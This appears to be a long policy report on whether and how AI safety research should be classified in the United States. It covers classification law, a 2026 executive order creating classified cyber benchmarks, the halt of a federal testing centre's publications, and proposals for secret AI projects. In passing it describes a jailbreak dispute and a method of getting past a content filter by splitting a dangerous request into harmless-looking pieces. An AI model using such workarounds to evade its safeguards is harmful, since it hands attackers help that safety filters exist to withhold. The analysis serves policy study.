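# Classifying frontier AI safety research: who is kept out, and what it costs civilian defenders

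## What classification means and which AI safety research it could cover

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems currently available. Classification legally restricts information to people whom the government has vetted (or "cleared") and who need it for official work. Governments have mostly classified information about weapons, intelligence and diplomacy. Some national-security commissions and security-minded authors now want to classify parts of AI safety research, above all test results about what an attacker could do with a model. Some of them also want to classify the methods that keep models under control.

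Others want that research published, because the people who protect hospitals, banks and ordinary software mostly lack security clearances and would lose access along with the attackers. A middle camp would let the state test models in secret and share its findings with selected outsiders. In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the order provides for a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. How much more of the field could be classified depends partly on the law, and the ordinary classification rules cover less than readers might expect.

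### The ordinary rules

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still governs most American classification. In August 2026, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, cited the order as the source of the current rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). ISOO was still issuing guidance on classification forms in late September.

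Under the order, an official may classify a piece of information only if all of the following hold:

- The official has the authority to classify, which belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and the people they designate.
- The US government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- The information pertains to one of eight listed subjects. The ones closest to AI are weapons of mass destruction, "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" relating to national security, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
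- The official judges that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The condition about ownership and control probably matters most for AI. When a company tests its own model on its own machines for its own purposes, the government neither owns nor controls the result, so this order does not cover it. Whether some other power could is a separate legal question. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security".

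The level depends on the expected harm from disclosure: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An official with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and an official with significant doubt about the need to classify must not classify. The official has to describe the damage from disclosure, but none of the four conditions concerns the damage from withholding, such as harm to a hospital that never hears of a flaw in its systems.

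To read classified information, a person needs a clearance (a favourable decision on eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know". Under the Obama administration's order, the last of these means that someone in the executive branch has decided the person requires the information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorised governmental function. Agencies may pass classified information to hospitals and to companies that run critical infrastructure, but each recipient there must meet the same conditions. In an emergency, with an imminent threat to life or in defence of the homeland, an agency head can brief people who do not meet them. The information stays classified afterwards, so a utility that received such a warning could not simply forward it to its suppliers.

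Secrecy under the order has an end date. The official must first try to name a date or event after which the information stops being sensitive. For a finding about a software flaw, that could in principle be the day the vendor ships a patch. If the official can't name one, the default is ten years, which is a very long time for a test score on a frontier model, and the official can extend it to 25. People who already have lawful access can challenge a classification, and outsiders can ask for a declassification review. Neither route is quick. ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals waiting before the panel that decides them, over half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline.

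### Other restrictions that people confuse with classification

Restricted Data is the US category of nuclear-weapons information nicknamed "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the definition from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. Information on these subjects is secret without an official first having to assess the damage its release could do.

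Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) applies the category to information that the government creates or possesses, or that others create or possess on its behalf. It excludes information that a private organization keeps in its own systems and did not get from an agency or create for one. Outsiders accept the handling rules through agreements such as contracts and grants. Sharing CUI requires only a "lawful Government purpose", which is a looser test than need to know and includes the work of state and local authorities.

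Export control is a licensing system for goods, software and technical knowledge that go to foreigners, and it can apply even when nothing crosses a border. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*, a section of the Commerce Department's rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release* extends this to oral and written exchanges, so a conversation can count as an export. Whether the exchange needs a licence depends on the technology and the other person's country.

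Prepublication review requires researchers to show a manuscript to a sponsor or agency before publishing it. The requirement usually comes from a contract, a grant or a clearance agreement. The sponsor may only want to protect a patent, or may have the right to refuse publication altogether.

The last two interact. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, results that researchers intend to publish, and are free to publish, fall outside the export rules, but they can fall back in once a researcher or company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. According to Berkeley Lab's guidance for its staff, *fundamental research exclusion exemption*, scientists lose the exemption if they accept a sponsor's right to approve publication or limits on the citizenship of team members. They keep it if the sponsor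 reviews the work only to protect patents or its confidential data. So a team that holds back a hacking test out of caution and shows it privately to a foreign colleague may need an export licence that it would not need if it published the test.

### The 1985 directive on open research

The starting point for university research is a Reagan-era directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189. It dates from a Cold War argument about Soviet access to American science. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had found that a good deal of US technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that little of it came through universities and open scientific communication.

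NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The products of this research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". When national security requires control over federally funded research, the government is to use classification. The funding agency should decide whether to classify the work before it awards the grant or contract, and should review the work periodically afterward. It may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified work, except as statutes provide.

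Universities still rely on this. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021, updated May 2025), a guidance page, takes its definition from the directive. But the protection has two gaps that matter for AI. The exception for statutes leaves room for other controls. The directive also concerns federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, which it distinguishes from proprietary research and industrial development, and much of what AI companies do falls into those two categories. NSDD-189 doesn't promise openness for the work of a company's safety team, though the team also has no federal grant through which an agency could classify that work.

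### Four kinds of safety research

"Safety research" covers work of quite different sorts, and an argument for hiding one sort may not carry over to the next.

- A danger finding is a test result showing that a model can, or cannot, help with serious harm such as cyberattacks or weapons. An example is the evidence that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could far outpace humans at finding and exploiting new software vulnerabilities, which Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) names as a main reason for the June order. A test in which a model fails counts too.
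- Alignment methods are techniques for making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly.
- Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to explain or predict its behaviour. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers inside the model, e.g. to flag cases where the model gives an answer that its internal state marks as false.
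- Work on safeguards concerns the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, and the ways around them. A filter that blocks requests for working attack code is a safeguard. A report that users can get past the filter by splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces belongs to the same field.

Findings about a model's dangers fit the order's subject list most easily, and known weaknesses in the safeguards of a model the government uses would fit too. Alignment and interpretability research seems harder to classify. It would have to qualify as a scientific matter relating to national security, and the order exempts basic research unless an official can show that the connection is clear.

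### Who the civilian defenders are

Civilian defenders are people without clearances who protect systems. They want different things from the research:

- Academic and independent researchers want enough detail to repeat a test, find its mistakes and work on countermeasures.
- Developers who build AI models or products on top of them want alignment methods they can copy, and reports of broken safeguards so that they can check their own.
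- Software maintainers, many of them volunteers, want to know which kinds of flaw a model finds easily, and ideally which flaws it found in their code.
- Hospitals, banks and utilities rarely need the method. They need to know how fast they must now patch, which of their systems are most exposed and whether a given model is safe to let into their network.

The last group could often manage with a good summary, but the researchers need the method because they can't check a score without it.

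### One paper under each restriction

Suppose a university team gives a model 100 known flaws in open-source software and the model writes working attacks for 40 of them. The team's paper reports the score, lists the flaws and describes the software that let the model act on its own.

| Restriction | Who may read it | Who may discuss it | Who may build on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (open publication) | Anyone | Anyone, including foreign colleagues | Anyone |
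| Classified as Secret | People with clearance, a signed agreement and need to know | The same people, among themselves | The same people; new papers that restate the secret parts carry the marking too |
| Restricted Data | Does not apply to hacking; a result on nuclear-weapon design would go only to people with authorised access | The same people | The same people |
| CUI | People with a lawful government purpose, cleared or not | The same people | Recipients, within their agreement |
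| Export control, where a licence is required | US citizens and permanent residents; others with a licence | The same people, even in a conversation on campus | Teams whose foreign members hold licences |
| Prepublication review | The team and the reviewer until approval, then anyone | As the contract allows until approval | The team at first, others after release |

The paper's row depends less on its contents than on who paid for it. If a defence agency funded the project, the agency could have classified it before making the award. If it did not, and a grantee comes to believe midway that a result needs classification, the Obama administration's order requires the grantee to protect the result and send it to the agency, which then has 30 days to decide. A hobbyist who runs the same test at home on an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) has no such duty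 under the order. The exception is Restricted Data, which is defined by subject, regardless of who funded the work.

The same fact can also be both classified and public. If an agency repeats the university's test and classifies its own result, the university's paper stays public, but the publication of an identical number does not automatically declassify the agency's. An official could then be unable to confirm a published figure. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually harmless government-held items if together they reveal something new that meets the standard. An example might be a table that matches each model's strengths to the software that particular power stations run. If only a small portion of a document is classified, officials are supposed to put that portion in a separate addendum whenever practicable. For the university's paper, that could mean publishing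 the score and method but withholding the attack code.

### Trade secrets and restricted models

A company that keeps an alignment method to itself is using trade secrecy, which requires neither an official's approval nor a finding that disclosure would cause damage. Trade secrecy mainly binds the company's own staff and partners, through their contracts. The company can publish the method whenever it likes, and a competitor who works it out independently is free to use it. If the method is classified, the people who hold it cannot publish it until an authorised official declassifies it. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition, the usual purpose of a trade secret.

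Restricting a model limits who can run it, regardless of what they know about it. Federal News Network reported that the June 2026 order lets developers work with the government to pick "trusted partners" who get early access to certain frontier models. A bank on that list could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software without seeing a classified test score. A researcher who isn't on the list might read a detailed public paper about the same model but have no way to check it. If a model's weights are open, the government can still classify its own test results, but anyone with enough computing power can run a similar test and publish the results.

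## What the United States has kept secret since June 2026

As far as the public record shows, the only part of AI safety research that the US government has classified since June 2026 is its own process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Officials have also withheld a good deal of unclassified material, including the rules for reviewing new models and the reports of the civilian centre that used to test models in public. A hospital's security staff can't read any of this, though officials could publish the unclassified material at any time.

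### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the Federal Register published the full text three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security 60 days to set up a system for reviewing frontier models. The Pentagon acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), its electronic-intelligence agency, and Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The three departments must consult the Commerce Department, where the government's civilian AI testers work, but Commerce does not lead the work.

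The departments must build a "classified benchmarking process" that assesses advanced cyber capabilities and sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes the final decision on what counts as covered, in consultation with CISA and the President's cyber and science advisers. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

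They must also design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

Under the order, the period in the middle item ends when trusted partners get the model, which could be well before the public does. Press accounts usually shorten this item to "30 days before release". The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models.

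The words "as appropriate" matter a lot for civilian researchers, because an uncleared academic would benefit only if the agencies wrote an unclassified version, which the order doesn't require. The order also doesn't define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

Section 3 of the order covers only cyber capabilities, so the order is narrower than some of the alarm about it suggests. It does not classify alignment methods, interpretability work or tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons. Companies and universities are still as free to publish their own hacking tests as they were in May.

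The order mostly offers small institutions tools instead of information. Section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity services, including covered models "where appropriate". It also sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws. By contrast, a presidential memorandum of 5 June, which the Congressional Research Service also describes, directs national-security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

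### CAISI stops publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Administration officials told CAISI within days of the June order to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Journal's unnamed sources said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. CAISI continued to test models internally and work with other agencies.

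Until then, CAISI had been the main government body that tested models before release and told the public about their capabilities and relative performance. In September 2025, it published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones on performance, cost and security. A bank could have used that comparison to decide which model to let into its network. According to the Journal, the audience for CAISI's findings was the public and other researchers, but it is unclear how many hospitals or banks relied on them.

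Officials also had CAISI take down a May announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The announcement only named the cooperating companies and contained no test results, so a concern about leaking attack methods does not easily explain its removal.

None of this reporting describes the instruction as a classification decision. CAISI's openness had never had firm legal backing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the parent institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Publication therefore depended largely on officials' support, which they could withdraw with a phone call.

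The halt began as an interim measure, but it outlasted the order's deadline of 1 August. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on 8 November that the centre had still not resumed publishing. By then it had no permanent head and a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which still publishes results.

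Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By November, the Associated Press had found no public explanation, and the White House had not responded to the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order and before anyone had finished the classified tests, the administration restricted two models by other means. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers.

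Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable was for general use, and Mythos had some safeguards lifted for security work. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific reason, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic has a great deal of money at stake, and the government has not published its own account. The news site Transformer reported in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that the decision apparently stemmed from a report from Amazon.

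On 26 June the government partly relented in a letter to Anthropic. Critics often say that around 100 organisations have access to the most capable models, and that figure comes from this letter. Albergotti and Smith (2026) first reported it for Semafor in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, writing that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "more than 100 US institutions", including major companies and government agencies. A Reuters report, which the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard ran as *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, gives the same number from an unnamed source, who added that many of the recipients already belonged to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a group of about 100 well-known technology companies and institutions. The figure therefore describes access to one model in late June. Companies not on the list still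 faced licensing restrictions.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy counts nineteen days of shutdown in all and complains that nobody has published the criteria for getting onto the list. OpenAI faced a milder restriction. At the government's request, it launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners. The general launch was approved about two weeks later, according to the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

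The directive took away a tool that outside researchers could have used to check both sides' claims. It did not make any research paper secret, and nobody classified these models.

### A rulebook for a few companies

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework. The technology site The Next Web reported the same day that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but withheld (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials met the large AI companies on 4 August. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that could see the details.

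What outsiders know comes from leaks. The fullest account is by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, a newsletter for Fortune. She reports that:

- the framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national-security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said that it clearly defines neither condition;
- it appears to leave out open-weight models, and companies that release them don't know whether they could submit one;
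- a mix of administration officials runs the review, with no single agency in charge;
- during the review a submitted model sits in a high-security environment, with detailed access logs and limits on its use by the company's own employees.

The gap for open-weight models is odd if the purpose is to stay ahead of dangerous capabilities. Nolan points out that Washington worries most about open-weight models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Chinese developers wouldn't volunteer for an NSA review anyway, but the gap leaves American developers of open-weight models uncertain, and some fear that customers will move to closed models that appear to have government approval.

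CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that by mid-September the framework was still confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies had to release a review's results or even say that one had happened. The public knows about OpenAI's submission of its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it. He called the process productive.

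A month later the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unclear, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a ban would matter a lot to UK AISI, which needs access to unreleased models to test them. Conner also mentions in his Center for American Progress article that several senators had asked the administration for information about the framework.

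### The Super Intelligence Force and the accord

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate AI policy and recommend how the government should oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other members include the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The Force has 120 days to report, so its report is due at the start of February 2027.

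Its priority is the reporting of incidents in which AI systems cause harm. In October Clayton said the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that companies must answer for systems that hack someone else's website. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, companies and federal agencies would use the reports to identify harms and coordinate their response. Clayton also wants candid talks between government and industry. Neither idea commits anyone to telling the public, but a hospital might still benefit, because Clayton described telling Anthropic to help organisations affected by its AI agents patch their systems.

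The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Its duties include recommending enforcement priorities and acting as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force's founding memorandum lists six tasks, none of which is publishing safety findings.

Members of the Force met six companies on 3 December to discuss an accord on safety controls that the companies had signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines they agreed. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for monitoring the alignment of its models. By the end of January, a committee of its board should review compliance. These commitments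 come closer to addressing alignment than any of the other new arrangements, and they leave the methods to the companies. CNA lists no deadline for publishing the auditors' findings.

The Pentagon's AI office, newly renamed the Super Intelligence Office, also shows small signs of secrecy. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in late November experts were urging it to share the kind of information it used to provide. Pressure from Congress will probably grow. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of AI companies, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

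### Which parts are classified

| Item | Legal position | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The government's cyber tests and the threshold for a covered frontier model | Classified under section 3 | Cleared officials |
| The result for a particular model | Part of the classified process, but agencies may share it | Developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| The voluntary framework | Unclassified and unpublished | The companies that took part |
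| CAISI's assessments since June | Unpublished on White House instructions; no reported classification | CAISI and other agencies |
| The list of organisations cleared for Mythos 5 in June | Unpublished; no reported classification | The Commerce Department and Anthropic |
| The evidence behind the June export-control directive | Unclear | The government; Anthropic heard part of it |
| Alignment and interpretability research by companies and universities | Outside the order | Whoever the researchers choose |

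Most of the secret items that outsiders complain about are not formally classified. When officials withhold a framework without classifying it, they don't have to say what damage its release would do, and outsiders have no classification decision to challenge.

### The reasons for secrecy and the objections

The administration has said little in its defence. The order's opening says advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". When the Journal asked about CAISI, a White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. The White House did not answer CBS's repeated requests for comment on the framework.

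Outsiders have made a better case for secrecy. In an August column for Semafor, Reed Albergotti argued that the government isn't hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. He thinks the real use of the reviews is to let the government prepare early for what is coming, and that it would want to keep knowledge about cyberattack and defence private anyway. He concedes that wholly secret testing does not inspire confidence, and that nobody approves drugs or cars that way.

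I think his argument is stronger for the tests than for the framework.

If the document contains little worth hiding, publishing it would do little harm. A set of test problems is more sensitive, because an adversary who had it could work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, opposes the order but concedes this point in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok 2026). De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. She also gives a possible reason for hiding a threshold. If it is based on the amount of computing power used in training, developers can arrange their work to stay just below it.

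The critics mainly object to secrecy about the rules and oversight surrounding the tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, wrote to the White House asking for the framework, and the group's Tim Harper told CBS that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Hickok complains that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the government's auditors no role. She adds that smaller companies and academics can't find out how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently.

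The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has a more practical worry about who does the testing. Its analysis *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. Because the tests are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a depleted agency is running them well. Amos Toh, a senior counsel at the center, told the Associated Press that Clayton's appointment shows the administration treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

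Opposition to the withheld framework crosses party lines. Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, both on the right, joined Free Press and Public Citizen in signing a letter that asks for the framework's release. These are advocacy groups with declared positions, and they rarely agree. According to The Next Web, they argue that secrecy could entrench the most powerful labs, because a company that knows the parameters of a review can build for them while everyone else has to guess.

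### What civilians have lost so far

Some of the losses are on record:

- CAISI's public assessments stopped in June and had not resumed by 8 November. Researchers and buyers of AI systems lost a government source that they could read without a clearance.
- Every customer lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, including people who used them to find and fix flaws. More than 100 institutions got Mythos back after two weeks, and others waited longer.
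- The general public waited about two weeks for GPT-5.6.
- Developers outside the August meeting, above all those who release open-weight models, can't tell whether the framework applies to them.

The more serious harms are still predictions. Hickok expects that many security professionals at companies running critical infrastructure will never learn how a model scored. That follows fairly directly from the order, but she doesn't identify a company that was harmed as a result. The coalition's claim about entrenchment is plausible, but the effect would take years to show up in the market. Conner warns that a president could give early access to one political party and deny it to the other, a scenario he calls hypothetical.

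Hickok, De Mooy and the Brennan Center do not name a breach that a published assessment would have prevented. Outsiders would struggle to find one, because they would need to know what the unpublished assessment said. They also cannot easily check whether the order's promise to small institutions has been kept. The reported recipients of Mythos 5 include Fortune 500 companies and government agencies, but without the full list, outsiders cannot tell whether any rural hospital received it.

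## The case for classifying dangerous findings and alignment research

The fullest arguments for secrecy come from outside the Trump administration, and most predate the June 2026 order. Proponents mainly want to protect the know-how for building more powerful AI. They say less about findings on AI's dangers, and those who discuss alignment research mostly want more of it. Several of their plans could still make alignment work secret, because alignment researchers would move into a government project or a sealed laboratory along with their colleagues.

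### What each proposal would keep secret

The best-known official proposal came in 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. As quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), it urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work.

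That is a call to build a technology, and it doesn't propose classifying alignment research. It could still lead to such research being classified, because the ordinary classification rules could cover an alignment method a federal AGI programme developed.

People in this debate also often mention the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2021, and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which reported in 2025. Their headline recommendations concerned money, skilled workers, supply chains and keeping sensitive technology or data out of Chinese hands, and did not include classifying alignment research.

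Gladstone AI, a firm that briefs governments on AI risk, has published two plans. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote the first, *Defense in Depth*, for review by the State Department, although its title page says that the views are the authors' own. Its two main concerns, according to Claims Journal (2024), were that someone could steal advanced AI from poorly secured companies and that the companies could lose control of it. Its remedies, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, include a government "AI observatory" to evaluate threats and share information, public funding for alignment research, and early controls on the open release of powerful models. Edouard Harris told VentureBeat that once a developer releases a model openly, someone else can retrain it as a weapon and nobody can take it back.

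The second plan gives a more alarming account of spying. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, recommends that the United States secure its AI companies and prepare for a national project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The executive summary recommends that the project keep assessing the best techniques for controlling AI, but does not propose classifying them. Gladstone redacted parts of the published report, including a description of the capabilities that the project should develop against rivals, but left in a long list of security weaknesses in American laboratories.

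Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his book-length *Situational Awareness* (2024), he names two things to protect:

- model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a finished model;
- algorithmic secrets, the technical breakthroughs that someone would need to build the next one.

He wants both treated like the blueprints of a bomber or a submarine. All research staff would have security clearances and work in a SCIF, a sealed facility for handling secret information. Managers would divide knowledge among small groups, and the National Security Agency would regularly try to break in. In a later chapter, *The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 a few hundred core researchers will have moved to a secure site under some form of government control. He says he is describing what will happen, not recommending it, but he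 also calls the project the only sane option.

He doesn't ask the government to classify safety research. In his chapter *Superalignment*, he praises published work on reading a model's internal state to detect lies, and complains that only a few dozen people work seriously on keeping very advanced AI under control. But "all research staff" would include a company's alignment team, so its work would fall under the same restrictions unless somebody made an exception.

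*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) contains the proposal closest to a classification law. Under this proposal, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, Congress would empower certain agencies to classify AI research, including work done outside government, and researchers would publish their findings once the government declassified them. The proposal targets the research behind frontier models. The paper compares computer chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science.

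Mark and Scher write that their paper "does not specifically endorse prioritizing" this policy, and most of the paper is about whether American courts would allow it. But they also call the policy "sound" and say the government "should employ" it together with a licensing system for new models, so they seem to be cautious supporters. They want to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, so they have no obvious reason to hide a test that shows a model is unsafe. A broad rule could still cover such a test if the paper reporting it also explained how to make the model more capable.

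### The premises of the argument

These authors disagree about means, but they rely on much the same argument. It needs four premises:

1. The knowledge is decisive. Whoever has it gains a large military or economic advantage, or the ability to do great harm.
2. Rivals don't have it yet.
3. Secrecy would keep it from them for a useful length of time.
4. The delay is worth more than what open research would have found in the meantime.

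To argue that secret methods could be decisive, Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to roughly a third each year. Keeping methods secret for two years would then be worth as much as having a computing cluster ten times larger, and four years would be worth one a hundred times larger. He thinks American controls on chip exports raise Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold, which would make methods more valuable to protect than chips.

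His estimate has some support. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), states that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The report adds that some insights might also make dangerous capabilities easier to obtain.

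All of this concerns methods that make models more capable. A finding about a model's dangers doesn't give a rival any of that efficiency, though it may show that a capability is within reach or which attack is worth trying. Alignment methods fit the premise least, even on Aschenbrenner's own account. In *The Project*, he fears that if foreign spies stole a very powerful model, everyone would depend on the safety precautions of China and North Korea. That fear is a good reason to want Chinese and North Korean developers to know how to keep a model under control. The case for hiding alignment methods from them therefore depends on the further claim that these methods also make models more capable.

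The claim that rivals lack the knowledge is harder to defend, especially given Gladstone's evidence. Harris and Harris write that all the leading American AI companies are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party, and that until somebody secures them "there is no lead for us to lose". Much of their evidence comes from anonymous insiders. One researcher described a running joke that his company was the leading Chinese AI lab. They also cite public cases, including that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms.

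If they are right, classifying a company's research papers today would mostly keep them from American academics, since Chinese intelligence could read the drafts. The companies have to improve their security first, which is probably why both Gladstone and Aschenbrenner write so much more about security than about publication rules.

Harris and Harris also point out that American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies. One former researcher said that the government wasn't even allowed to talk to people at the companies, and that the companies were trying to crack down on researchers they suspected of talking to the government. China's government may therefore know more about a new model than the US government does. This is a strong reason to make companies report dangerous capabilities to officials, but a weaker reason to keep the reports from the public, because officials could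 still release most of what they receive.

Aschenbrenner is fairly optimistic that secrecy can work. He guesses that only a few dozen people at a company need the details of any given breakthrough, and those people could be vetted and watched. He points to trading firms that have kept their methods private for years, even though an employee could reveal the essentials in an hour's conversation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think insights can be protected, but with more difficulty than weights, because a company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers while its insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. They count 44 ways an insight could leak, and the experts they consulted rated human weaknesses as highly exploitable even by unsophisticated spies. The two strictest of their five security levels would restrict researchers' travel and communication,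 and might need government help. They leave others to decide whether any insight deserves this treatment. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objects more bluntly, predicting that China will find out what American developers are doing whether or not the American public does.

### What the delay would buy

The most persuasive argument for classification, at least for people who worry about AI safety, is that secrecy about algorithms would slow a rival and leave more time for safety work. Aschenbrenner argues that a country one or two years ahead can stop at a critical moment and spend, say, six extra months on alignment, but that with a lead of only one or two months it can't stop, because its rival would overtake it.

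He also answers the complaint that security slows research. If strict rules slowed American companies by 10%, the country would keep 90% of its progress as an advantage, whereas faster research that leaked would give it no advantage. A company that accepted the slowdown alone might fall behind its competitors, but he argues that the country would be better off if every company accepted it.

The 10% figure is an illustration, though, and it measures how fast models become more capable. The fourth premise also requires an estimate of how much safety research secrecy would prevent, such as an outsider's correction to a flawed test or a graduate student's improvement to an alignment method. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Mark and Scher give one. The blog post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that security good enough to stop a state would slow safety research "a lot". RAND's researchers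 expect security to conflict more sharply with productivity when it protects insights than when it protects weights. Aschenbrenner counted a few dozen serious researchers in the field in 2024, so losing even a handful of outside contributors could hurt it.

A secret project could try to replace them from within. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project, proposes:

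- a separate team for each approach to alignment, since nobody knows which will work;
- an internal audit team, separate from the people who manage the risks;
- a channel for staff to dispute safety decisions, with a representative who speaks for them so that they can stay anonymous;
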